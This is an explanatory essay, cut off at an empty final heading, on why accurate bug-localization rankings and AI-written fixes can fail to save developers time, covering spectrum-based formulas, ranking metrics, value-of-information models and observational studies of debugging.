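# Why Accurate Automated Recommendations Can Fail to Help Users

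## What ranking tools do, and how accuracy differs from usefulness

A ranking tool is software that orders the possible answers to a question from most to least likely to be right. Search engines do this with web pages, diagnostic aids with diseases, and bug localization tools with the files, methods or lines of a program that may have caused a reported failure. Researchers usually judge a ranking tool by its accuracy, meaning how near the top of the list a right answer appears. Often nobody has checked whether a more accurate tool helps its users more. Some studies that did check found that users with an accurate list were no faster and no more successful than users without one. This question has been studied most in bug localization.

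### Finding a bug

A developer learns of a bug from a failing test or from a bug report. *D&C* (Koyuncu, Bissyandé and colleagues, 2019) describes a bug report as a plain-language account of a problem someone had while using the software. It may include steps to reproduce the problem, or a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when the program crashed. A large project has thousands of source files, and the report might not say which one contains the bug.

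*Empirical Evaluation of the Tarantula Automatic Fault-Localization Technique* (Jones and Harrold, 2005) describes how a developer usually searches for a bug. She runs the program on an input that makes it fail, sets breakpoints (places where the program will pause), inspects the values in memory until one is visibly wrong, and then works backward to the code that produced it. She still has to understand why that code is wrong, decide what should replace it, and make sure the change breaks nothing else.

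Ranking tools do only part of the work of finding a fault. In *Visualization of Test Information to Assist Fault Localization*, Jones, Harrold and Stasko start from four tasks that earlier observers had seen developers perform during this work: identifying the statements that failing runs execute, picking out suspicious ones, forming a hypothesis about what is wrong, and restoring the program's variables to a particular state. Jones and colleagues designed their tool, Tarantula, to help with the second task and left the hypothesis to the developer.

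### Two ways to rank the suspects

*Bench4BL* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes two main families of tool by their input. The first uses text, treating the bug report as a search query and the source files as the documents to search, on the assumption that a report and the code behind it tend to share words. If a user complains that the total on an invoice is wrong, a file full of variables named "invoice" and "total" will rank high. Later tools in this family added other clues, and Koyuncu and colleagues list several: similar bugs that developers fixed before, the length of a file (longer files are more likely to contain bugs), class names in the report, the stack trace, and the file's history of faults. These tools never need to run the program. Their weakness is that people report symptoms, and the words for a symptom may not appear anywhere near the code that causes it.

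The second family works from test runs. Most serious projects have a suite of automated tests, each of which runs some of the code and either passes or fails, and standard tools can record which lines each test executes. Lines that failing tests execute and passing tests mostly avoid are the natural suspects. Researchers call this spectrum-based fault localization, and Tarantula is the classic example. For any line of code, let *f* be the share of all failing tests that execute it and *p* the share of all passing tests that execute it. Then

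suspiciousness = *f* / (*f* + *p*)

A line scores 1 if only failing tests execute it, 0 if only passing tests execute it, and 0.5 if every test executes it. Using shares instead of raw counts matters because passing tests usually far outnumber failing ones. In an example from Jones and colleagues, all 10 failing tests and 20 of 200 passing tests execute the same line. Raw counts (10 against 20) would make the line look fairly unlikely to contain the fault, but the shares, 100 percent and 10 percent, give it a suspiciousness of 0.91.

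Jones and Harrold work through a 13-line program that should return the middle one of three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. Its one mistake is on line 7, which sets the answer to *y* instead of *x*. The program passes five of six tests and fails one.

| Line | Failing tests that execute it | Passing tests that execute it | Suspiciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the fault) | 1 of 1 | 1 of 5 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 1 of 1 | 2 of 5 | 0.71 |
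| 4 | 1 of 1 | 3 of 5 | 0.63 |
| 1, 2, 3, 13 | 1 of 1 | 5 of 5 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 8 to 12 | 0 of 1 | 0 to 2 of 5 | 0 |

The failing test gives the program 2, 1 and 3, and it returns 1. One passing test, with 3, 3 and 5, also runs the faulty line 7, but the result is correct because *x* and *y* are equal. Such coincidences are common, and they cause stricter methods to fail. In this example, a method that discards every line run by a passing test would discard line 7 and return an empty list, while Tarantula ranks line 7 first.

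Line 7 assigns *y* to *m*. Lines 5 and 10 make the same assignment, and both are correct. To see that line 7 is wrong, the developer has to trace the conditions above it and work out that the program reaches it only when *x* lies between the other two numbers. Jones and Harrold write that she "would find the fault at the first statement that she examined". This assumes that she does the tracing, an assumption later researchers named perfect bug understanding. The score doesn't help her with it. It only ranks the lines, so 0.83 puts line 7 above a line with 0.71 but does not mean that line 7 has a five in six chance of being faulty.

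Researchers have since proposed many other formulas. *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) uses Tarantula and newer ones such as Ochiai. Ochiai divides the number of failing tests that execute a line by the square root of (all failing tests × all tests that execute the line). It ranks the lines of the 13-line program in the same order as Tarantula.

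### Scoring a ranked list

Researchers score a ranking by comparing it with the files developers changed to fix past bugs. Lee and colleagues collected 9,459 reports of bugs that developers had fixed in 46 open-source Java projects. They gave the tools only the information available when each report first came in, and counted the files changed in the fix as the correct answers.

This literature uses two measures throughout. Top-k accuracy is the share of cases in which a correct answer is among the first *k* suggestions. Mean reciprocal rank is the average, over all cases, of 1 divided by the rank of the first correct answer. Suppose a tool handles three bug reports, and the first correct file appears at ranks 1, 4 and 10, respectively. Top-1 accuracy is 1/3, Top-5 accuracy is 2/3, and the mean reciprocal rank is (1 + 1/4 + 1/10) / 3, or 0.45.

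The reciprocal makes this second measure very sensitive to changes at the top of the list and nearly insensitive to changes further down. Moving the file at rank 4 to rank 1 would raise the mean from 0.45 to 0.70, whereas moving the file at rank 10 to rank 5 would raise it only to 0.48. The measure is also easy to misread. Lee and colleagues interpret a value of 0.5 as a correct file within the top two suggestions, but a tool would also get 0.5 if it ranked a correct file first for half of the reports and found none for the others. Since both measures are based only on the first correct file, a tool that finds one of the six files changed to repair a bug can be counted as completely successful.

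On a cleaned version of the same benchmark, Koyuncu and colleagues' own tool ranked a correct file first for about 50 percent of bugs, in the top five for 77 percent and in the top ten for 85 percent. Its mean reciprocal rank was 0.63, compared with 0.43 to 0.52 for earlier tools. Yet they wrote that they knew of no developers who had adopted a tool of this kind, which they attributed mainly to insufficient accuracy. That explanation is plausible, since their tool's first choice was wrong about half the time, and it implies that greater accuracy would increase adoption.

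*Taming Multi-Output Recommenders for Software Engineering* (Treude, 2022) describes one of the few bug localizers with a real user interface. The tool lists file paths without showing how the files relate to each other or to the bug report, so the developer has to open and judge each one. Treude argues that rank measures cannot establish whether a suggestion put a developer on the right path. *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid* (Alaboudi and LaToza, 2020) notes that researchers have mostly assumed that developers will debug better if they have fewer statements to consider. A benchmark cannot test that assumption, because it involves no developers and no comparison with working unaided.

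### One developer, one correct suggestion

If a test fails and a tool puts the faulty file at the top of its list, the tool is accurate in that case, whether or not anyone opens the list.

*Measured benefit* is the difference the tool makes to time, success or quality, compared with working without it. Suppose the developer fixes the bug in 25 minutes with the tool. Without it, she might have needed an hour, or she might have gone straight to the same file and finished in 20 minutes because she had no list to read. It is impossible to tell which from her time with the tool alone. She can't debug the same fault again without knowing what she learned the first time, so experimenters have to compare groups of developers, or the same developers on different bugs.

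*Perceived usefulness* is how much a user believes the tool improves her work. She may credit it with a discovery she would have made anyway. If an answer looked obvious once she had seen it, she may forget that the tool saved her an hour.

*Trust* is a developer's attitude that the tool will help her in a situation where she cannot be sure. *Reliance* is acting on the tool's advice. The two often go together, but a developer who distrusts the tool may still open the top file because looking takes only a few seconds, and one who trusts it may be too absorbed in her own theory of the bug to consult it. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A single correct suggestion cannot show whether a developer does this, because someone who accepts every suggestion would accept that one too.

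Developers at Google have encountered real cases of most of these. *Catching Developers in the Flow* (Ziftci, Greene and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowAgent, an AI agent that tries to repair failing tests before a developer submits a change. Unlike a ranking tool, it proposes the repair itself, along with a short summary of the cause. Three experienced developers reviewed 195 of its suggestions and judged 131 of them, or 67 percent, correct. One developer interviewed for the study confirmed that the agent's output was right and would have saved a lot of time, but it gave no benefit because it arrived after a long manual search through the logs. Once FlowAgent was running across the company, it produced fixes that made the tests pass for 421,818 changes, but the system discarded 126,310 of those fixes, or 30 percent, because the developer had already edited or submitted the code.

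Another developer read the suggested fix on one screen and typed it in by hand on another, to avoid a possible conflict with other edits. The developer relied on the suggestion, but the usage logs do not record this as an applied fix. According to the logs, developers previewed a fix on 65,069 of the 295,508 changes that received one and applied it on 28,554, just under 10 percent of the total. That figure is not the share of suggestions that were right or the share that helped, because it leaves out retyped fixes and includes any that a developer applied without much thought.

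### When software writes the fix

FlowAgent ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model well behind the best of late 2026. Current language-model agents search a project, find the relevant code and write the change with little help. Claude Fable 5.2 resolves 93.0 percent of the 731 real programming issues in SWE-bench Pro, according to LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Pro* leaderboard. The same model scores 49.1 percent on FrontierCode 2.0, up from 32.4 percent for its predecessor, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. FrontierCode has a stricter standard. In the previous version, a change had to pass tests and also be good enough to merge into the project, by criteria that the project's maintainers wrote, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page. The two benchmarks also use different tasks, so the stricter standard may not explain the whole gap. But the evaluation group METR (2026) had maintainers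 review test-passing changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half.

A person reviewing an agent's change faces much the same problem as the developer with her ranked list. The change may well be right, but she has to confirm that, and she may save little time if she has to work out the cause of the bug herself. Reviewers also find such judgments hard. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) summarizes an earlier study in which professional developers assessed 189 machine-written fixes, with five developers assigned to each, and all five agreed on only 118. They sometimes accept bad changes, too. In the projects that *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) covers, 3.7 percent of accepted agent changes later needed a confirmed repair, compared with 2.3 percent of accepted human changes. *Dynamic Cogeneration of Bug Reproduction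 Test in Agentic Program Repair* (2026) reports that code owners at Google who review AI-written fixes strongly prefer each fix to come with a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new, because the test gives them more confidence in the fix.

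## When a correct recommendation is worth little: the theory

### The assumptions behind a ranking score

Researchers use rank as a stand-in for a developer's effort. *How to Evaluate Statistical Fault Localization* gives the usual definition for Tarantula, in which a line's rank is the number of lines with the same or higher suspiciousness, including the line itself. In Jones and Harrold's 13-line program, the faulty line 7 has rank 1. Line 1 has rank 7 because three lines score higher and three others tie with it. Ties count because a developer might read the tied lines first.

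The faulty line's rank equals the number of lines a developer reads only under four assumptions: she reads the list from the top without skipping anything, she recognizes the faulty line as soon as she sees it, she needs no other line to repair the bug, and the bug has one correct location, which researchers can look up in the project's history.

In *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* (2012), Rößler disputed all four. On the order of reading, he objected that developers jump around in such lists and give up after a certain number of lines, while researchers reported rank as a percentage of the program's code. In a program of a million lines, a rank of one percent is 10,000 lines down the list.

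### Perfect bug understanding

Parnin and Orso had named the assumption about recognition a year earlier, in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* They divide debugging into localization (finding the statements responsible), understanding (working out the root cause) and correction (deciding how to change the code). *Perfect bug understanding* is the assumption that a developer who looks at a faulty statement on its own will detect the fault, understand it and know how to correct it. They tested this with developers and concluded that it is generally unrealistic.

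How far it holds depends on the bug. *Evaluating the Impact of Experimental Assumptions in Automated Fault Localization* (Soremekun, Kirschner and colleagues, 2023) describes a short program that turns marks into grades. The program tests for "greater than" where it should test for "greater than or equal to", so a student whose mark falls exactly on a boundary gets an A. A developer who has seen the failing test will probably spot the mistake at once.

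*Improved Bug Localization with AI Agents Leveraging Hypothesis and Dynamic Cognition* (2026) describes a harder case from the database Apache HBase. After HBase rolled back a table, a backup copy that should have been deleted remained in the cluster. The code looks correct at first because it restores the table and then calls a method that deletes the copy. A developer who opened that method would find nothing wrong and would have to go on to the method that performs the rollback. A tool could rank the right file first for this bug and still leave the developer to do nearly all of that work.

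The grading program also shows why one correct line may not be enough. It has the same mistake on three lines, and top-1 accuracy only requires a tool to rank one of them first. A developer who fixes only that line leaves the error at the other two boundaries.

Soremekun and colleagues estimated how much such simplifications matter. They reviewed 63 papers on automated debugging from 2017 to mid-2022. In 41 of 86 relevant experiments, researchers counted only the code up to the first faulty statement. (Soremekun and colleagues call this perfect bug understanding too, although it concerns how many statements a developer needs, not whether she recognizes them.) Researchers assumed that the fault lay in one continuous stretch of code in 28 of 60 relevant experiments, and that it was where developers had fixed the bug in 44 of 58.

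Soremekun and colleagues then applied 19 localization techniques to bugs in C programs. On average, a developer reading in ranked order would read 19 percent of a program to reach the first faulty statement and 27 percent to reach all of them. For faults in several separate places, the figures were 15 and 26 percent. The amount she has to read rises by about half in the first case and by about four fifths in the second. The researchers report these differences as 12 and 16 percent of the effectiveness score, which are smaller because the score measures the code a developer can skip.

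They also showed pairs of diagnoses to 76 people, a little over half of them professional developers or testers and the rest students and researchers. Given a choice between one fault location and all of them, 63 preferred all. Between the root cause and the place of the recorded fix, the vote was 41 to 35. These are opinions, and people may prefer a fuller list without working any faster with it.

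### One bug, several places to fix it

Rößler's most radical objection was that a bug has no single right location. He called the fix in a project's records an accidental choice among infinitely many possible ones. Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues report an example from Microsoft in *The Design Space of Bug Fixes and How Developers Navigate It*. A program with at least four layers displayed disk sizes that were far too large, because the lowest layer reported kilobytes and the user interface expected megabytes. The engineer could correct the lowest layer or convert the number in any layer above it. If he converts it in a middle layer, a tool that suggests the lowest layer gets no credit, even though it has found the source of the error. Engineers in the study estimated that a median of 52 percent of their bugs had more than one possible fix, though individual answers ranged from 0 to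 100 percent.

*Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) provides firmer evidence. The researchers had 12 participants, nearly all professional developers, diagnose and repair 27 real bugs in two widely used C programs. For 18 of the bugs, at least one participant found a correct fix that was conceptually different from the original fix. For instance, if a program crashes because a piece of memory was never set up, one developer might set it up and another might add a check that it exists.

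But the participants agreed much more about causes than about repairs. More than three quarters of them independently named the same location as relevant for most of the bugs, and on average about 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same diagnosis. So Rößler was right that the recorded fix is often one of several, but a ranking tool still has a target that developers would accept. However, a typical diagnosis covered ten statements, usually in three or four separate stretches of code, which counts against the assumption that a developer needs only one statement.

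Rößler's remedy was to explain the bug instead of locating it. His tool, BugEx, starts from a failing test and generates similar tests, some of which pass. It compares what the program did in each test and returns a short list of the differences associated with failure. He planned to offer it to a programming class of about 200 students, alongside a conventional ranking and a source of random feedback, and see which one the students kept requesting. The paper reports no results, so his claim that explanations would help developers more was still a hypothesis.

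### Credit for a near miss

A wrong suggestion can still be useful if it is close to the fault. *Which Feature Location Technique is Better?* (Hill, Bacchelli and colleagues, 2013) compares the developer to a traveler from New York who wants to reach San Francisco. Directions to Berkeley are wrong, but she can easily find her way from there, whereas directions to St. Petersburg, Russia, are useless. Both count as the same error under top-k accuracy and mean reciprocal rank.

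Hill and colleagues proposed a measure called *rank topology* that can distinguish between tools with the same reciprocal rank. It uses the shortest route from the list of suggestions to each place that developers changed to fix a bug. The length of a route is the rank of the suggestion at which the developer leaves the list, plus the number of steps she then takes through the code, mostly by following calls from one method to another. The score is the average of 1 divided by this length. Suppose two tools both rank the method that needs fixing fifth, so each has a reciprocal rank of 0.2. The first tool's top suggestion is a method that calls the one that needs fixing, so the length is 1 + 1 = 2 and the score is 0.5. The second tool's first four suggestions are unrelated to the bug, so the length is 5 and the score is 0.2.

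Code is so interconnected that counting steps this way could give almost any list a good score. For one bug in JabRef, a bibliography manager, all 20 places that needed changing were four or five steps from the top suggestion. But some of those routes went through a general-purpose method for opening windows, and a developer would have had no particular reason to follow them. Hill and colleagues therefore count a step only if the text of the methods it connects is similar enough to the bug report.

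Hill and colleagues tried their measure, rank topology, on six JabRef bugs, comparing lists from a real search method with random lists that had the correct answers at exactly the same ranks. Rank topology gave the two kinds of list different scores, which the usual measures can't do. For one bug, however, a random list scored better than the real one, even assuming the developer using the real list never took a wrong turn. Hill and colleagues took this as a sign that ordinary rank scores mislead, but with so few bugs it could also be chance. No developers took part, and the model still assumes that developers read the list in order and leaves out the time they lose on wrong turns. Rank topology is a more sensible way to score a list, but results from these six bugs don't show that lists with better scores save anyone time.

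### What information is worth

*Information Systems in Management Science* uses decision theory to define the value of information as the value of the outcome with the information minus the value of the outcome without it. By this definition, true and relevant information is worth nothing to a person who would have done the same thing anyway.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, use the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points if caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, and the other outcomes lose nothing. Taking the umbrella is the better choice only if the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose it rains on one day in five. A forecast that puts the chance at 10 percent on some days and 30 percent on others may be sound, but both figures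 are below one third, so a sensible person leaves the umbrella at home either way and gains nothing from the forecast. A forecast that was always right would save her 20 points a day on average.

For advice to someone who already has knowledge of her own, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the marginal value as

*v*(A | H) = *v*(A, H) − *v*(H)

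Here *v* is the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve with the information in brackets, H is what the human knows, and A is the advice. A benchmark measures something closer to *v*(A), the value of the advice on its own. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of *v*(A | H) to *v*(A) can be any number from zero upward, so a benchmark score does not limit how much or how little a tool will add for a particular person.

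The ratio is near zero if a tool ranks a file first because the file appears in a stack trace the developer has already read. It can be very high if neither the user's information nor the tool's is enough alone. Amin and colleagues describe a rare disease for which a doctor will start treatment only above a certain level of confidence. Neither the doctor's bedside observations nor the AI's analysis of past records reaches that level alone, but the two together do.

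Guo and colleagues use a nearly identical formula, with the person's past decisions in place of H. They point out that a low value can mean either that the advice has little bearing on the question or that the person already uses the same information. In their experiment with online participants, people improved more over their unaided decisions when the AI model contained more information that their own judgments lacked.

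Both formulas assume that the user makes the best possible use of everything she is given, without spending time or effort. In practice, she may misuse the advice, and she always spends time reading and checking it.

### A worked example

Suppose a tool's first suggestion is right 80 percent of the time, and a developer needs 5 minutes to check it. If the suggestion is wrong, she searches for the fault as she would have without the tool.

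| Developer | Minutes without the tool | Minutes with the tool, on average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would search for 20 minutes; can recognize the right file | 20 | 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 | Saves 11 |
| Would find the file in 2 minutes | 2 | 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.4 | Loses 3.4 |
| Would search for 20 minutes; cannot recognize the right file, so searches anyway | 20 | 5 + 20 = 25 | Loses 5 |

The tool is equally accurate in all three rows. In general, if *p* is the chance that the suggestion is right, *r* the chance that she recognizes a right suggestion, *s* her search time without the tool and *c* the time it takes to check, then

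average saving = *p* × *r* × *s* − *c*

With this tool, a developer who always recognizes the right file saves time only if she would otherwise have searched for more than 6.25 minutes. Even a perfect tool would delay the developer with the 2-minute search by 3 minutes, and it wouldn't help the one who can't recognize the file.

Now suppose a developer would search for 20 minutes without the tool, and recognizes the right file half the time when the tool recommends it. At 80 percent accuracy, the tool saves her 3 minutes on average. Raising its accuracy to 100 percent would save her another 2 minutes. If she instead always recognized the right file, she would save another 8 minutes at the current accuracy. Researchers who work only on accuracy may therefore save users less time than they could by helping them recognize correct recommendations.

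The time needed for checking is also easy to underestimate. Parnin and Orso note that before a tool like Tarantula can rank anything, someone may have to record the test runs and label each one by hand. In some settings, this could take more time than the tool saves.

Finding the file is also only part of the job. If finding it takes 20 minutes, and understanding and fixing the bug takes another 30, an instant tool that was always right would save at most 20 of the 50 minutes. Participants in Böhme and colleagues' study reported spending an average of 32 minutes diagnosing each bug and 16 minutes writing the fix. The diagnosis time includes understanding as well as searching, so it doesn't show how much time a ranking tool could have saved. But even a tool that delivered the entire diagnosis would have left participants a third of the work. The 48-minute total partly reflects the instructions,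 which asked participants to spend about 45 minutes on each bug.

### Four conditions for help

These examples suggest that a correct recommendation helps if it is new to the user, recognizable as right, usable for the next step and quick to check. Each condition can fail while the others hold. The Google developer who received a correct fix from FlowAgent after a long search through the logs could recognize and use it, but no longer needed it. With the HBase bug, a developer would not recognize a correct recommendation as right. Murphy-Hill and colleagues interviewed an engineer whose web application sometimes failed with on-screen keyboards, and one possible remedy was to change how the browser worked. A tool that pointed to the browser might have told him something new and easy to confirm, but he could not have acted on it if someone else controlled the browser. And confirming a recommendation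 with a three-hour test run takes too long if the developer could find the fault in one hour.

In practice, though, the conditions are not independent. Knowing a program well makes it easier to recognize the faulty file, but it also shortens the search that the tool would replace. The developer who saves 11 minutes must know the program well enough to judge a suggestion in 5 minutes, yet still need 20 minutes to find the file alone. Recognizing a correct suggestion and checking it quickly are also hard to separate. Most developers could confirm a correct suggestion eventually, so "cannot recognize it" often means that confirming it would take as long as searching.

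A user can also do without recognition if she trusts the tool. Suppose the developer in the last row of the table skips the check and starts work on whatever file the tool suggests. One time in five the file is wrong, and she wastes 30 minutes on it before searching for 20. On average she loses 0.2 × 50 = 10 minutes, half of what she would spend searching alone. Trusting the tool stops saving time once a wrong file wastes more than 80 minutes, which is quite possible if she puts a faulty change into the product. She also still has to understand the code well enough to repair it.

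Even together, the four conditions do not guarantee a benefit, because they leave out the time lost on wrong suggestions. If the tool were right only 20 percent of the time, the first developer in the table would spend an average of 5 + 0.8 × 20 = 21 minutes and lose 1 minute, even though every correct suggestion met all four conditions. Accuracy therefore has to be high enough that *p* × *r* × *s* exceeds *c*. Beyond that point, each further gain in accuracy helps less if the user would have found the file quickly or may not recognize it.

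Users can also draw the wrong conclusion from good advice. Suppose a developer has narrowed a fault down to two files and gives the first a 60 percent chance. A tool that is right 80 percent of the time picks the same file. If the tool's evidence is independent of hers, her confidence should rise to 86 percent, so the advice is useful even though it confirms her guess. If the tool only used the stack trace she had already used, her confidence should stay at 60 percent. People tend to treat the two situations alike, a mistake known as correlation neglect, and a developer who does so may skip a test that would have exposed her error. Amin and colleagues prove that when people double-count shared evidence in this way, an informative recommendation can make their decisions worse than no recommendation. In their model, this happens when the person and the tool share a lot of evidence and the tool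 adds too little new evidence to make up for the double-counting.

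## Watching developers use bug localization tools

The four conditions for help come from reasoning about an imagined developer, so it is useful to compare them with a study of developers at work. In *Toward an Understanding of Developer Behaviour while Using Bug Localization Tools*, Diaz Pedreira, Lopez and Wermelinger (2026) observed eleven participants working through four realistic bug localization tasks in a controlled environment. The researchers varied how much information a specialized tool supplied and asked participants to think aloud as they worked. The preliminary findings cover how developers interact with the tool, what role social and contextual information plays, and how developers solve the problem. The researchers conclude that bug localization is complex and suggest that adoption of a tool depends on more than its accuracy.

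This is early work from an ongoing study. EASE (2026), the software engineering conference that accepted the paper, gave it a ten-minute slot in a session that included short papers and emerging results. In *invitation to a study on information for locating bugs*, Wermelinger (2025) had recruited volunteers for what appears to be the same study. Each participant was to read some bug reports and output that the team's machine-learning tool had produced in advance, then look through the project while talking about which files might need correcting. The team did not expect participants to find the faulty files, and participants would not write fixes. If the study followed this plan, it did not measure success rate or repair time, so it cannot show a measured benefit. Participants also did not decide whether to adopt the tool, so the point about adoption is inferred from how they behaved in a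 single session.

*On the Integration of Spectrum-Based Fault Localization Tools into IDEs* (2024) draws on a study in which six professional developers had to fix bugs. Each completed four debugging sessions while thinking aloud, using an Eclipse plugin that uses test runs to rank code by how likely it is to be faulty. The researchers, who used ChatGPT to help process the transcripts, identified 17 things the developers expected from such a tool and compared them with the features of existing tools. These expectations show what developers want, but developers may want features that would not save them time.

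Studies of debugging without a ranking tool show more fully what a developer still has to do once the right file is open.

### From the right file to the fault

For *A Grounded Theory of Debugging in Professional Software Engineering Practice*, Li and Coblenz (2026) observed seven professional developers and analyzed recordings of five more who livestream their programming. The 12 developers worked on 17 debugging tasks in their own projects, for 11 hours in total. Researchers build a grounded theory from observations, here mostly from what the developers said, instead of starting with a hypothesis to test.

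On average, the developers spent 12 percent of their time reproducing the bug, 57 percent building a mental model of it, 13 percent writing a fix and 18 percent checking the fix. The mental model is a developer's picture of how the relevant code works and what might be going wrong. In 9 of the 17 tasks, a developer tried a fix and then had to return to the mental model to work out the cause. Four tasks remained unresolved, and all four ended while the developer was still building the mental model.

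The 57 percent includes both finding the code and understanding it, so a tool that names the right file can remove only part of it. One developer's session suggests that this part can be small. While fixing an accessibility problem in an unfamiliar web application, the developer guessed the file's name from the conventions of similar projects and quickly opened the right one, then read the function line by line to decide whether it needed a fix. A perfect ranking would have saved only the moments spent guessing, and the developer would still have had to read the function. Li and Coblenz saw line-by-line reading in 16 of the 17 tasks, but searching through files in only about half.

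In the same session, several developers first reasoned backward from the failure to a file or function that might be responsible, then forward through the code, predicting what each step would do. A ranking tool can shorten the backward part. AI agents can have similar trouble with what comes next. In the SWE-Explore benchmark, where an agent has to return a ranked list of relevant code sections, agents reached the right area but missed the crucial lines, according to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*.

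None of the developers stated a formal hypothesis. They kept track of what they did not know and voiced loose guesses that were often too vague to test. One developer, debugging a form that should have filled itself in, suspected a conflict between components, faults in the submit step and the parser, and a connection problem. To avoid jumping to conclusions, the developer checked none of these right away, but worked down through the program from the visible page and found the cause in the use of one TypeScript operator. A developer who works this way may treat a tool's first suggestion as just one more guess to keep in mind.

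Reading code was not always enough to find a bug. A developer of a healthcare application saw that something was wrong with a patient ID but had to run the program in a debugger to be sure, and this led them to a faulty text-matching pattern. One streamer spent nearly two hours on an icon problem, switching between reading functions and pausing the program to inspect its variables, but didn't solve it.

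A bug from the experiment by Böhme and colleagues shows what a developer may still have to understand after a tool has found a relevant line. The program `find` lists files that meet a condition, and `-mtime -2` should list those less than two days old. Instead, it listed files exactly two days old. To interpret the condition, the program uses a function that checks for a plus or minus sign and, if there is one, moves the reading position past it. The program calls this function twice. The second call starts at the "2" and finds no sign, so the program treats the condition as an exact match.

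The diagnosis refers to four lines in three functions. One of them is the first call, which looks like any other function call. The Ochiai formula gives this line and 25 others the top suspiciousness score, 0.98. A developer who picked out the right one would still have to discover that the function changes the reading position, and that a later call depends on it. The project's fix added code to save the position and restore it afterward, without changing any existing line.

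Participants could also misunderstand a bug after finding a place to change. They submitted 290 patches across the 27 bugs, and 97 percent passed the test that had originally failed, but only 63 percent passed the researchers' code review. Of the 108 incorrect patches, 60 broke something that had worked before, 22 fixed only part of the problem, 19 treated a symptom, and 7 changed something that should have been left alone, such as an outside library. One incorrect patch for the `find` bug restored the reading position only when the condition had a minus sign, so `-mtime +2` would still fail.

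Even so, locating a bug can be the hardest part of debugging. Böhme and colleagues' participants rated four bugs as very difficult to diagnose, and three of those had one-line fixes. In one, a single wrong operator corrupted the memory of the program `grep`, which then crashed far from the faulty code. A tool that pointed to that operator might have saved a lot of time, provided the developer saw what was wrong with it. *What we can learn from how programmers debug their code* (2021) reports a survey in which 71 percent of programmers found a bug of theirs easy or very easy to reproduce and 68 percent found it easy or very easy to fix, but only 39 percent found it easy to locate. The sample was strongly biased in education and experience, and respondents may have counted much of the work of understanding the bug as part of locating it.

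### Following cues through the code

*How Programmers Debug, Revisited* (Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues, 2013) uses information foraging theory to explain how developers move through code. The theory compares a person looking for information to an animal hunting by smell. The developer is the predator, and the prey is whatever she needs to know to fix the bug. Words in the code, such as a method's name, are cues. Scent is her sense of how likely a cue is to lead to the prey, and she follows links, such as the one from a method call to the method itself, toward the strongest scent.

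Lawrance and colleagues estimated scent by comparing the words near a link with the words of the bug report. Each word in a file gets a weight,

weight = *f* × log(*N* / *n*)

where *f* is how often the word occurs in the file, relative to the file's most frequent word, *N* is the number of files and *n* is the number that contain the word. In a project of 1,000 files, a word found in 10 of them has a second factor of 2 (using base-10 logarithms), and a word found in 500 has one of only 0.3. Rare words therefore count for more. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists of weights, which is 0 if they have no words in common.

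The researchers built these estimates into a program that predicts where a developer will go next. It predicted the movements of 10 professionals debugging an open-source program better than comparable models that left out scent. The professionals' comments as they worked also concerned scent far more often than hypotheses.

Ranking tools that treat a bug report as a search query use nearly the same calculation as their basic method, so they will tend to favor the files a developer would probably try first on her own. Such a tool could add most when the right file shares few words with the report and the tool finds it through some other clue. But that file has little scent, so she has little reason to believe the suggestion. No one in Lawrance and colleagues' study used a ranking tool, so this is a prediction from the theory. It also applies less to tools that work from test runs, since they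 use evidence she can't get by reading.

*To Fix or to Learn?* (Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of foraging theory in which a developer tends to choose the action with the highest expected value of information per unit of expected effort. The bare file paths that Treude describes give the developer few cues about each file's value. Li and Coblenz found that developers tried to learn as little of the code as they could while still fixing the bug, so ten suggested files add to the reading they are trying to limit.

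A developer's task also matters. Piorkowski and colleagues gave 11 computer science students the same bug in jEdit, a code editor with almost 100,000 lines of code. Six had to fix the bug, and five had to learn enough about it to help a new colleague fix it. The two groups looked for similar information, but the learners more often chose where to go next from an overview, either the list of files or the list of search results. The difference in starting places was statistically significant across 81 decisions (*p* = 0.002). A ranked list of files is also an overview, so it may suit a developer who is learning about a bug more than one who is hurrying to fix it. One bug and 11 students are weak evidence for that, and students can be very different from professionals. In Böhme and colleagues' pilot, five students who rated their own C skills as advanced or expert submitted five patches between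 them in a day, while a professional in the main study took 21.5 hours to work through all 27 bugs.

### Colleagues, history and access

Li and Coblenz found that developers relied on other people and on the project's history more than earlier studies had reported. One developer, who knew less than 5 percent of an operating system kernel with over a million lines of code, spent almost two and a half hours on a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for each other forever. That included 52 minutes finding out which change had introduced the bug, 12 minutes looking for earlier fixes and 13 minutes reproducing the bug in a smaller setting. The latest version already contained a fix, but this was hard to see because another contributor had used the version control system in an unusual way. A tool could have ranked the right file first without telling the developer that a fix already existed.

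Other developers got help by asking. One streamer asked a fellow maintainer specific questions about where in the code a problem arose, and another found the root cause while discussing it with viewers. A developer with a very slow web page couldn't access the code behind it and said one option was to talk to the team that ran it, but the task remained unresolved.

Some developers may need help understanding an issue report before they turn to the code. *Automatic Assistance to Reduce Information Overload during Software Issue Report Understanding* (2026) tested iSum, a tool that helps people understand issue reports and their discussions. The 30 developers in the experiment were more productive and accurate with iSum than without it. A score for how well a tool ranks files would not measure this kind of help.

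### Why a developer might call a correct suggestion unhelpful

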